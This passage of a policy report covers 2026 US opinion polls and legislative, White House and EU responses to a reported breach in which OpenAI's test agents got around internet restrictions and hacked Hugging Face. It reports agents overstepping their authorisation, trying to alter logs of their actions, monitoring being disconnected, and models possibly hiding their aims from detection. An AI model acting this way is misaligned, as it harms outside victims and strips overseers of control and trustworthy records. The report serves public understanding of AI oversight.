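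CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared in September, along with a second Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a *Politico* poll that Landymore summarised in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC followed in October with a poll that Fortune reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

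| Interviews in 2026 | Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | | | | |
| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm |
| 15–18 May | Fox News (Balara) | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very |
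| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 65% too quickly |
| 29 May–3 June | *The Argument* (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 27% likely |
| 3–8 June | Ipsos (Reuters) | 4,531 adults | Does the increased use of AI worry you? | 73% yes |
| 10–11 June | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Is losing control of AI a serious risk that Congress should ensure is addressed? | 84% agree |
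| 18–19 June | Verasight | 1,690 adults | Should the most powerful systems need independent review before deployment? | 89% support |
| 22–28 June | Pew Research Center | Adults | Does AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned |
| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 68% too little |
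| **Both sides** | | | | |
| 5 July–1 August | Rutgers | 5,154 adults | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation for innovation? | 59% strict |
| **After** | | | | |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 1,559 adult citizens | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 63% too quickly |
| September | *Politico* (Landymore) | Over 2,000 adults | What is the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds "moderate" or higher |
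| Published 18 September | CBS News | Adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac University | Adults | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 53% more harm |
| Published 8 October | AP-NORC (Fortune) | Adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |

Concern was high both before and after the disclosure, but most of the rows cannot be compared because the questions differ. Only Quinnipiac's question about harm and YouGov's question about speed appear in both periods.

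### Little change on the repeated questions

Quinnipiac's poll is the better of the two because it uses a random sample and has a longer history. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that 44 per cent of Americans expected more harm than good from AI in April 2025, 55 per cent in March 2026 and 53 per cent in late September 2026. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 per cent in both 2026 polls.

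The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, pessimism could have fallen by as much as seven points or risen by as much as three over the six months. That rules out a large increase after the breach, but not a small one.

Most of the increase had therefore come earlier. Over the same eleven months before March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 per cent. News of ROME's cryptocurrency mining had spread shortly before the March interviews, but it seems unlikely to have changed anyone's view of AI in schools.

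The question is not ideal for detecting alarm about rogue AI because it is about people's daily lives. A person could be horrified that AI agents had attacked a company and still expect AI to keep helping with recipes and emails.

YouGov's question has less of this problem, and its second poll came soon enough after the disclosure to catch an immediate reaction. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 65 to 63 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. A similar YouGov question had found 71 per cent in early May, so a slightly different wording or a few weeks made more difference than the breach did. AP-NORC found 64 per cent in October, close to YouGov's two later figures.

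In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent until June 2026. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT, but the well-known warnings about human extinction from AI also came in 2023, so we cannot use the polls to separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of reading those warnings.

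One result points the other way. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If concern did rise by then, the breach is only one possible reason. Landymore's article from the same week mentions two others: a warning from an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed.

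Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans before the breach. In March, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that its risks were very serious. The questions differ, but the gaps are similar. Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell among Democrats from 56 per cent in late 2024 to 44 per cent in the summer of 2026, and rose among Republicans from 45 to 56 per cent. Overall confidence barely changed over that period.

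### Concern about human survival

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The figure went into the headline, but this was apparently the first time Quinnipiac had asked the question, so the result cannot show that concern rose. Quinnipiac compared its question about harm with the March result but gave no earlier figure for survival, and neither its March announcement nor its list of repeated questions includes one.

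Since 2023, YouGov has asked a similar question about how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent that November in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). YouGov (2025) reported 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. In spring 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41 per cent were concerned.

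| When | Poll | What people responded to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% concerned |
| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% concerned |
| March 2025 | YouGov | The same | 37% concerned |
| June 2025 | YouGov | The same | 43% concerned |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | If anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% agree |
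| May–June 2026 | *The Argument* (Jain) | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |
| September 2026 | *Politico* (Landymore) | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | About 66% see at least a moderate chance |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

Much of the apparent tripling in fear of extinction over the summer of 2026 must come from differences between the questions. People can be concerned that something "could potentially threaten" survival without agreeing that everyone will die. Quinnipiac also asked about future systems, which might be capable of anything, and interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov's respondents filled in a form.

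Some of the difference may still reflect a change in opinion. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 16 per cent were very concerned, compared with 38 per cent in Quinnipiac's fifteen months later, which is a large gap to explain by wording alone. Asking YouGov's old question again would show how much opinion has changed.

People may also answer such a question out of general unease. In March, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were about AI, without mentioning survival. Eighty per cent were concerned, including 38 per cent who were very concerned, the same share as were very concerned about survival in September.

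The *Politico* result does not support Landymore's headline that a majority is "now terrified" of AI. Someone can see a moderate chance of catastrophe without being terrified, and a single poll cannot show the change that "now" implies. The 17 per cent who were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity are better evidence of strong belief. Only 26 per cent thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

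#### Belief without priority

People can also believe in the danger without treating it as urgent. In the poll that Jain presented, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, only about one in thirteen did so.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. With only two choices, a voter who worries about AI may still put prices and health care first because they affect the coming month. Some voters may have answered without much thought. Either way, the result shows a gap between what people believe about an issue and how important they consider it, which McCombs and Shaw's research on news coverage gives reason to look for. The 6 per cent figure also has plenty of room to rise, so it is a more sensitive measure of whether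 an event has changed public opinion than the many questions that nearly everybody already answers the same way.

### Support that could hardly rise

The ceiling effect is strongest for questions about regulation. In June, 89 per cent of adults told Verasight that they supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. In September, 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

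These figures should not be read as a three-point fall, because Quinnipiac mentioned a cost and Verasight did not. If Verasight had repeated its question after the breach and a third of the opponents had changed their minds, support would have risen from 89 to about 93 per cent. With a margin of error of 2.8 points in each poll, the researchers could barely have distinguished that rise from chance.

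The ceiling partly reflects how pollsters ask their questions. Verasight's published answers add up to 100 per cent with nobody recorded as unsure. An AI Policy Institute poll a week earlier found 71 per cent in favour of mandatory safety testing before release, 13 per cent against and the rest not sure. The institute also found that 84 per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should act, but it gave no opposing argument, and people tend to agree with statements presented this way.

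Opinion also had room to strengthen. Only 53 per cent of Verasight's respondents strongly supported independent review. In the Fox News poll, 40 per cent called federal action on AI extremely urgent and another 37 per cent called it very urgent. If the breach moved people from "very urgent" to "extremely urgent", the combined total would not show the shift.

Opinion is much less settled on stopping development than on safety testing, which a majority supports in every version of the question. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the same ban fell to 21 per cent. In September, 48 per cent of *Politico*'s respondents agreed with a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options in the same month, and 30 per cent chose to stop until the systems'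 safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Campaigners and lobbyists can therefore cite a respectable poll for almost any position on a pause.

### What people fear most

Most fictional rogue AIs act on their own, but Americans are more worried about people using AI to do harm. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

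A third of the public is still a lot of people, and those who chose humans may worry about agents too. In the same month, CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Someone who followed the Hugging Face breach closely could also reasonably have given either answer, because people had lowered the safeguards and the agents then went beyond their orders.

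People worry at least as much about losing their jobs to AI. In June, 53 per cent of respondents to an Ipsos poll feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Associated Press interviewed one respondent, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But his main concern was losing his job, and he could picture a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night.

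The top fear in a poll also depends on which options the pollster lists. Annenberg asked in June and July how AI would affect six areas of American life over ten years. Respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, with 69 per cent expecting a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61 per cent) and jobs (58 per cent). The list did not include loss of control.

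Polls from outside the United States are little help in measuring the effect of the breach. In Britain, the survey for Teneo found more worry about safety, misuse and loss of control than about jobs, but that was before July. On 25 September, YouGov asked the British public a daily question, *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. This combines the two dangers that Quinnipiac separated, so someone who trusts a company to keep its own agents in check but not to keep criminals out cannot answer accurately.

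### Who had heard of the breach, and what a panel would have shown

The Hugging Face breach could change only the opinions of people who heard about it, and no pollster appears to have published a national figure for how many Americans did. Most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it, according to its topline findings, but focus groups are not a national sample. Annenberg's results suggest that a large part of the public would have missed it, since 24 per cent had heard little or nothing about AI. If only a third of Americans knew of the breach in late July, and a tenth of those changed their minds about the speed of AI, YouGov's national figure would have moved by about three points, which is within the margin of error.

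The best way to find out whether OpenAI's disclosure changed public opinion would have been to interview the same people before and after it. Annenberg interviewed 1,320 people in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also answered in February and March, but this second round ended on 19 July, two days before the disclosure.

Annenberg's report measures changes in opinion between two rounds of its panel in two ways. Comparing the overall results of each round shows that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 11.8 points, with a margin of error of about 4.9 points. Calculating how much each person's own answer changed gives a rise of 12.5 points, with a margin of about 3.6. Following individuals gives a more precise estimate because it avoids comparing two partly different groups of people.

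That increase is larger than any change in answers to the repeated national questions around the time of the breach, and it happened in four months without a rogue AI incident. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by about three points, which could be due to chance. People seem to change their minds faster about a building that may go up nearby than about an abstract danger.

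A third round in August could have revealed changes of opinion that cancel out. If one American in twelve had become more worried about AI after the breach, and another one in twelve had decided the fuss was exaggerated, the national percentage would have stayed the same. The researchers could also have asked who had heard of the breach and checked whether those people's answers had changed more than other people's. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who follow technology news differ from those who don't, but the answers from March and July would show how much the two groups already differed.

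Rutgers may still have the data for a cheaper test. Its interviews ran for 16 days before the disclosure on 21 July and for 12 days starting that day. If people responded at a steady rate, about 2,900 answered before the disclosure date and 2,200 on or after it. Comparing the two groups should reveal any change of more than about four percentage points, provided that late respondents resemble early ones.

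A panel could even have tested the claim about films, which correlations cannot settle. Researchers would have had to ask people in the spring which films about AI they had seen, then check after the breach whether viewers of *The Terminator* became more alarmed than people of the same age and politics who had never seen it.

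## What governments did after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 barely moved the national polls, but some legislators responded within two days. The breach meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event because it was sudden and rare, it revealed the possibility of much greater harm, and officials seem to have learned of it when everyone else did. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on OpenAI's announcement, and Senator Mark Warner spoke to the company's employees after the announcement.

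The condition about a harmed community fits this breach less well. The main victim was one company, Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The breach also didn't disrupt daily life as the attack on Colonial Pipeline did, when Americans had to queue for petrol. Legislators who wanted a new law therefore had few harmed constituents to point to, although the story was alarming.

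### Policies that were already under way

Some measures that look like responses to the breach predate it. During Trump's first year back in office, his administration mostly left AI companies alone, following the arguments of David Sacks, the venture capitalist who then ran its AI policy. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, reports that in May 2026 Trump scrapped a draft order that would have required companies to submit their models for a government safety review. Sacks and others had convinced him that the 90-day review was too strict and would help Chinese competitors.

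In June Trump signed a milder order. It set up a framework for the government to spend up to a month vetting the most advanced models for national security risks before their release, ABC News reported. By then, officials had become alarmed at the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos. That month the government barred foreigners, including some of the engineers who had built it, from using the model, then lifted the ban two weeks later without explanation.

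The White House's sharpest change in AI policy that year therefore came before the breach. The officials behind it were worried that people could misuse a model that followed instructions.

Federal agencies had until 1 August to complete the framework. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from 6 August, cites a White House official as saying they met the deadline, though the government had not published the text. Later that month, officials told the leading developers that the government would check whether anyone could use new models to make biological weapons or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. These checks were not a response to the breach, even though they came after it. Trump had ordered the framework in June, and the checks were not aimed at a model that attacks a private company while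 its developer is testing it.

Congress was also working on AI policy before July. The week Trump signed the order, subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles said in a House Homeland Security Committee statement that members had been holding hearings and briefings on AI security for months. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte to override state AI laws for three years. Warner had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing, and after OpenAI's disclosure he said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed. This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which advocates attach existing proposals to new problems.

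### Bills, letters and a lawsuit

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model does something risky that its developer did not intend. The same day, six House members from both parties proposed having auditors accredited by the Commerce Department examine the security of the most powerful models. Two days is little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably drafted parts of both earlier.

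Other politicians used the breach to raise different dangers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell described the attack on Hugging Face at a hearing the following week, then turned immediately to viruses and biological weapons designed with AI.

On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI how rigorously it secured and monitored its test environments. More House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. Stanciuc (2026) counted 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the letter to Anthropic, though some members may have signed both. By 10 August, Anthropic had reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had got into outside companies' systems after a contractor mistakenly gave them internet access.

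Casar (2026) and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI 23 questions in the letter. They asked how often in the past year a model inside the company had gone beyond what it was authorised to do, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They also asked about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. They called for congressional hearings and asked OpenAI to publish its logs.

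OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing the logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and listed nine unanswered matters, including all of those above. Casar had also learned from the August reports that the agents first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May, and that the tests continued even though the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July.

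In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked why OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra after acknowledging that the new model was harder to monitor. He and Casar both complained that OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation by METR and Redwood. Blumenthal wrote that the investigators had received data for a single week, while Casar gave the period as 26 June to 13 July.

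None of these Democrats could force OpenAI to answer, because their party controlled neither chamber. Josh Hawley, a Republican, had more power as chair of a Senate subcommittee. He announced an investigation and sent OpenAI another 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the breach violated the state's law on access to computers. LASST asked for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for money. According to Liu, OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

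The White House chose voluntary commitments. Trump had complained on 7 August that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", and The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* noted that his administration had said very little in public about the incidents. At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Both that headline and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* use the phrase "morally binding", which implies that the commitment is not legally binding.

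In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the plan as a step towards self-regulation but noted that questions remained. Campaigners had already rejected that approach. In July Public Citizen (2026) used the breach to argue that voluntary alliances cannot compel companies to take part or hold them accountable when something fails. In September a coalition letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding government standards and mandatory audits.

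### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify.

Hawley asked why the ordinary principle "If you break it, you pay for it" should not apply to AI developers. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* also quotes him complaining that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then say they are not responsible for it. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy were planning an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack other people's systems.

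Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained why existing law might not be enough. A victim may be able to sue for negligence or over a defective product, but criminal laws on hacking usually require proof that a person intended the act, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 hacking law, so that people could sue the developer or user of an agent that carries out a cyberattack. For deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, he recommended strict liability, under which a company must pay even if it took reasonable care.

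Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots." He argued that the abilities of AI models were improving faster than the methods for controlling them, and that future models might hide their aims well enough to avoid detection. He wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Apollo Research does this kind of work and would probably gain from such a rule, but the proposal addresses a real weakness, since OpenAI's own staff had seen early signs of trouble in May without understanding them.

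Daniel Kokotajlo asked Congress to make companies give outsiders their incident logs and reveal how much computing power they spend on safety research. He also suggested limiting what they spend on making AI systems that improve themselves.

Some senators worried that limits would help China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place", since American developers could fall behind if China imposed no similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, though she also wanted stronger safeguards. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, was unlikely to let rogue agents run loose in its economy.

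Gallego's reply is convincing about agents operating in public, because the Chinese government has every reason to suppress software that disobeys. It is less convincing about laboratories, because a government that dislikes disorder might still let a favoured company build powerful models quickly in private, as long as nothing escaped. Peters and Ernst argued mainly against a pause. Their objection is much weaker against a rule on how to seal off a test, which would delay a developer far less.

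Kurt Gaudette, from the industrial security firm Dragos, described an attack in which a human used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed towards the network controlling the plant and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was mostly making existing kinds of attack faster and easier, and that many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks. He asked for better sharing of attack information and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack.

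Monterrey was not a case of rogue AI, because a person was using the system as intended. Despite its dramatic title, the hearing still covered the case, and changing a password may have been the most useful advice the subcommittee received that day. The 1983 hearings with a teenage hacker had similarly covered dishonest employees.

### The bills in December

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. By early December, attention had moved to three proposals that were more ambitious, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

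| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised version of an earlier bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main feature | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding standards, liability for harm to others, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

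It is unclear how much the breach influenced these bills. Trahan and Obernolte were working together before the breach and had introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act by early August. Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger ones. This matters to companies because California, New York and Illinois had all passed AI laws. Alarm about the breach may have made it harder to defend weakening those laws. But Democrats were also about to take control of Congress after the November elections, which gave them less reason to compromise. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised bill.

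The breach may have influenced policy even though no law had passed four and a half months later. Even NSDD-145, which needed only a president's signature, came 15 months after Reagan's question. Public opposition probably didn't cause the delay, since most Americans already supported independent testing. Legislators who agree that they should act can still disagree for a long time about which bill to pass. Semafor reported a growing consensus behind a bipartisan Senate bill, while Bernie Sanders was preparing one to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

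### Whether the remedies fit the failures

The breach exposed poorly contained tests, late disclosure, and uncertainty about who was liable. Each proposal below addresses part of one of these problems.

| Failure | Proposed remedy | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Weak containment | Review before release (June order, MONITOR Act) | OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved |
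| Weak containment | Government evaluators and tests before internal use (SAFE AI Act) | Their own tests would need containment too |
| Weak containment | Power to order a shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act) | Somebody has to notice the problem first |
| Weak containment | Inventories and tamper-proof logs of agents (Stop Rogue AI Act) | Voluntary for most organisations |
| Late disclosure | Report to the government within seven days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Staff must recognise an incident |
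| Unclear liability | Strict liability for death, injury and damage to infrastructure (Ohm) | Hugging Face lost data and suffered no such harm |
| Unclear liability | A right to sue over agents' cyberattacks (Ohm) | It works only after the damage, and the victim may not want to sue |

A review before release would have missed the breach because most of the agents involved ran on an internal research prototype. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally.

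But the breach happened during an OpenAI test, and more tests without better containment would create more chances for the same failure. Casar's August letter mentions two unauthorised actions by agents that the British government's AI Security Institute was testing, and a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Counting OpenAI's test and Anthropic's three cases, at least four organisations have run tests that affected the outside world or gave models internet access they were not supposed to have. The most direct remedy would be a binding standard for isolating dangerous tests and monitoring them as they run.

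Like the off switch in the invented shipping company case, the shutdown power is useful only once someone knows there is a reason to use it. OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers and could have stopped them at any time, but its staff did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. A federal official with legal authority to halt the model would have known even less. The power could be useful in a longer emergency, or if a company refused to act.

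Despite its dramatic name, the Stop Rogue AI Act proposes fairly ordinary measures. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. These organisations would keep a list of their agents, check what the agents do, and store logs that nobody can alter. Secure logs are relevant to the breach because the agents tried to change records of their actions. However, the bill is mostly about businesses that use agents, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a developer testing its own models. Only companies bidding for federal contracts would be under much pressure to comply.

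A seven-day reporting rule could have been most useful before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had reported its agents' unauthorised internet access of 26 May within a week, the Commerce Department would have known about it more than five weeks before the attack. The rule would have made no difference to OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which came one day after the company made the connection. Moran's bill would also require the department to tell Congress about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Both requirements depend on the company recognising the first event as an incident, which OpenAI did not do.

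Liability could help with containment as well, since a developer that expects to pay for its agents' damage has a reason to prevent it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions against others, a description that fits the breach. The Hawley–Murphy plan would cover hacking too, but its criminal penalties would face the difficulty Ohm described unless the text specifies whose state of mind counts. Neither would settle the argument over the Hugging Face breach, because legislatures seldom apply such penalties to past conduct.

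Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if its provisions fit the problem well, they could come late. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, those provisions would have started in mid-2028. Emergency orders to halt a model, however, would be available almost immediately.

"Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do" (2026), an opinion piece in *Common Dreams*, recommends enforceable limits on what agents are authorized to do, along with incident reports and independent evaluation. Such limits alone would probably have done little in July, because OpenAI had already forbidden the agents to use the internet and they got around the restriction.

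#### The case for an inquiry first

Legislators were choosing remedies while they still disagreed about basic facts, including how much data the outside investigators had seen. In July, Tech Policy Press published a call for an urgent congressional investigation. In September, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) proposed that the government examine "systemic failures" with a view to regulation. That is a wider task than working out what went wrong in one test, because it would include explaining why several testers had similar problems within a few months and why a company's own warnings did not stop its tests.

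An inquiry with legal power to demand documents could get answers that letters had not, such as how many earlier incidents OpenAI had and whether anyone had disconnected the monitoring. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a permanent federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams. An agency could compare incidents across companies and investigate without waiting for a senator to act. But a long inquiry could become an excuse to delay rules that are already clearly needed, such as a duty to report incidents.

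### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union could act under its existing AI Act, which already had rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, revealed in October that its AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had already looked at documents the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient.

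In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays that they could open that month or be delayed until January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

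Unlike Casar and Blumenthal, the Commission can punish a company that ignores its questions. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act. The exemption might cover the unreleased prototype but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If so, Europe's rules have much the same gap as an American review before release.

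Britain's role was unusual because a government body, the AI Security Institute, was among the testers whose agents overstepped, though it did disclose what had happened. Its experience suggests that public evaluators are no safer by default than private ones, which is relevant to American legislators' proposals to put government evaluators inside companies.

Chinese policy is harder to judge from outside. The *New York Times* reported that some Chinese officials had privately discussed a form of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser on Asia, told the paper that they seemed more interested in talks on AI than in talks on nuclear weapons or missile defence. This gives some support to Gallego's view that China has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled systems. At a G20 gathering around the start of September, American officials pressed other governments to take a hands-off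 approach to AI, even though the administration was by then reviewing new models at home.

### Who gains from a frightening story

One objection to basing policy on such incidents is that the companies benefit from them. John Thickstun, who had told the Associated Press that the disclosure suited OpenAI, argued that when the company calls its models dangerous, investors take that to mean they are powerful. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Other critics said the result was unsurprising because the test was run with lowered safeguards.

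The motive is plausible, but it cannot explain the attack, which Hugging Face was the first to announce. OpenAI also did not act as if it wanted as much alarming publicity as possible. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the disclosure that OpenAI had still not given the exact date of the attack, and the company later withheld the logs and the details of earlier incidents. It was sued and faced a possible European fine. A company could still gain by disclosing the parts of a frightening story that make its products look powerful and omitting the parts that make its management look careless. Independent investigation is a good answer to such selective disclosure.

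Another objection is that safety rules protect large companies from competition. According to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*, Sacks called a legislative plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Licences, audits and government reviews cost money, and a company with billions of dollars can pay for them more easily than a new one. The original version of the FRONTIER Act tried to reduce this problem by imposing lighter duties on smaller developers, but they would still face the heavier duties as they grew. Sacks also has commercial interests as an investor in technology companies.

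Hawley made a related complaint, accusing AI companies of asking for regulation only if they could write it themselves and also get an exemption from competition law. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) provides some evidence for this. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Sacks fears strict rules that small firms cannot afford, while Hashim fears weak rules that prevent stricter ones. These concerns are reasons to look at who drafted a bill and whom it exempts, but not reasons to think that the Hugging Face breach needs no response.

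The White House's reviews already exempt open models (those whose code users can change), including many Chinese ones. Some in the industry dislike this exemption. An executive quoted by the *New York Times* said that it made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. The executive's company may also have wanted its competitors to face the same burden.

#### The word "rogue"

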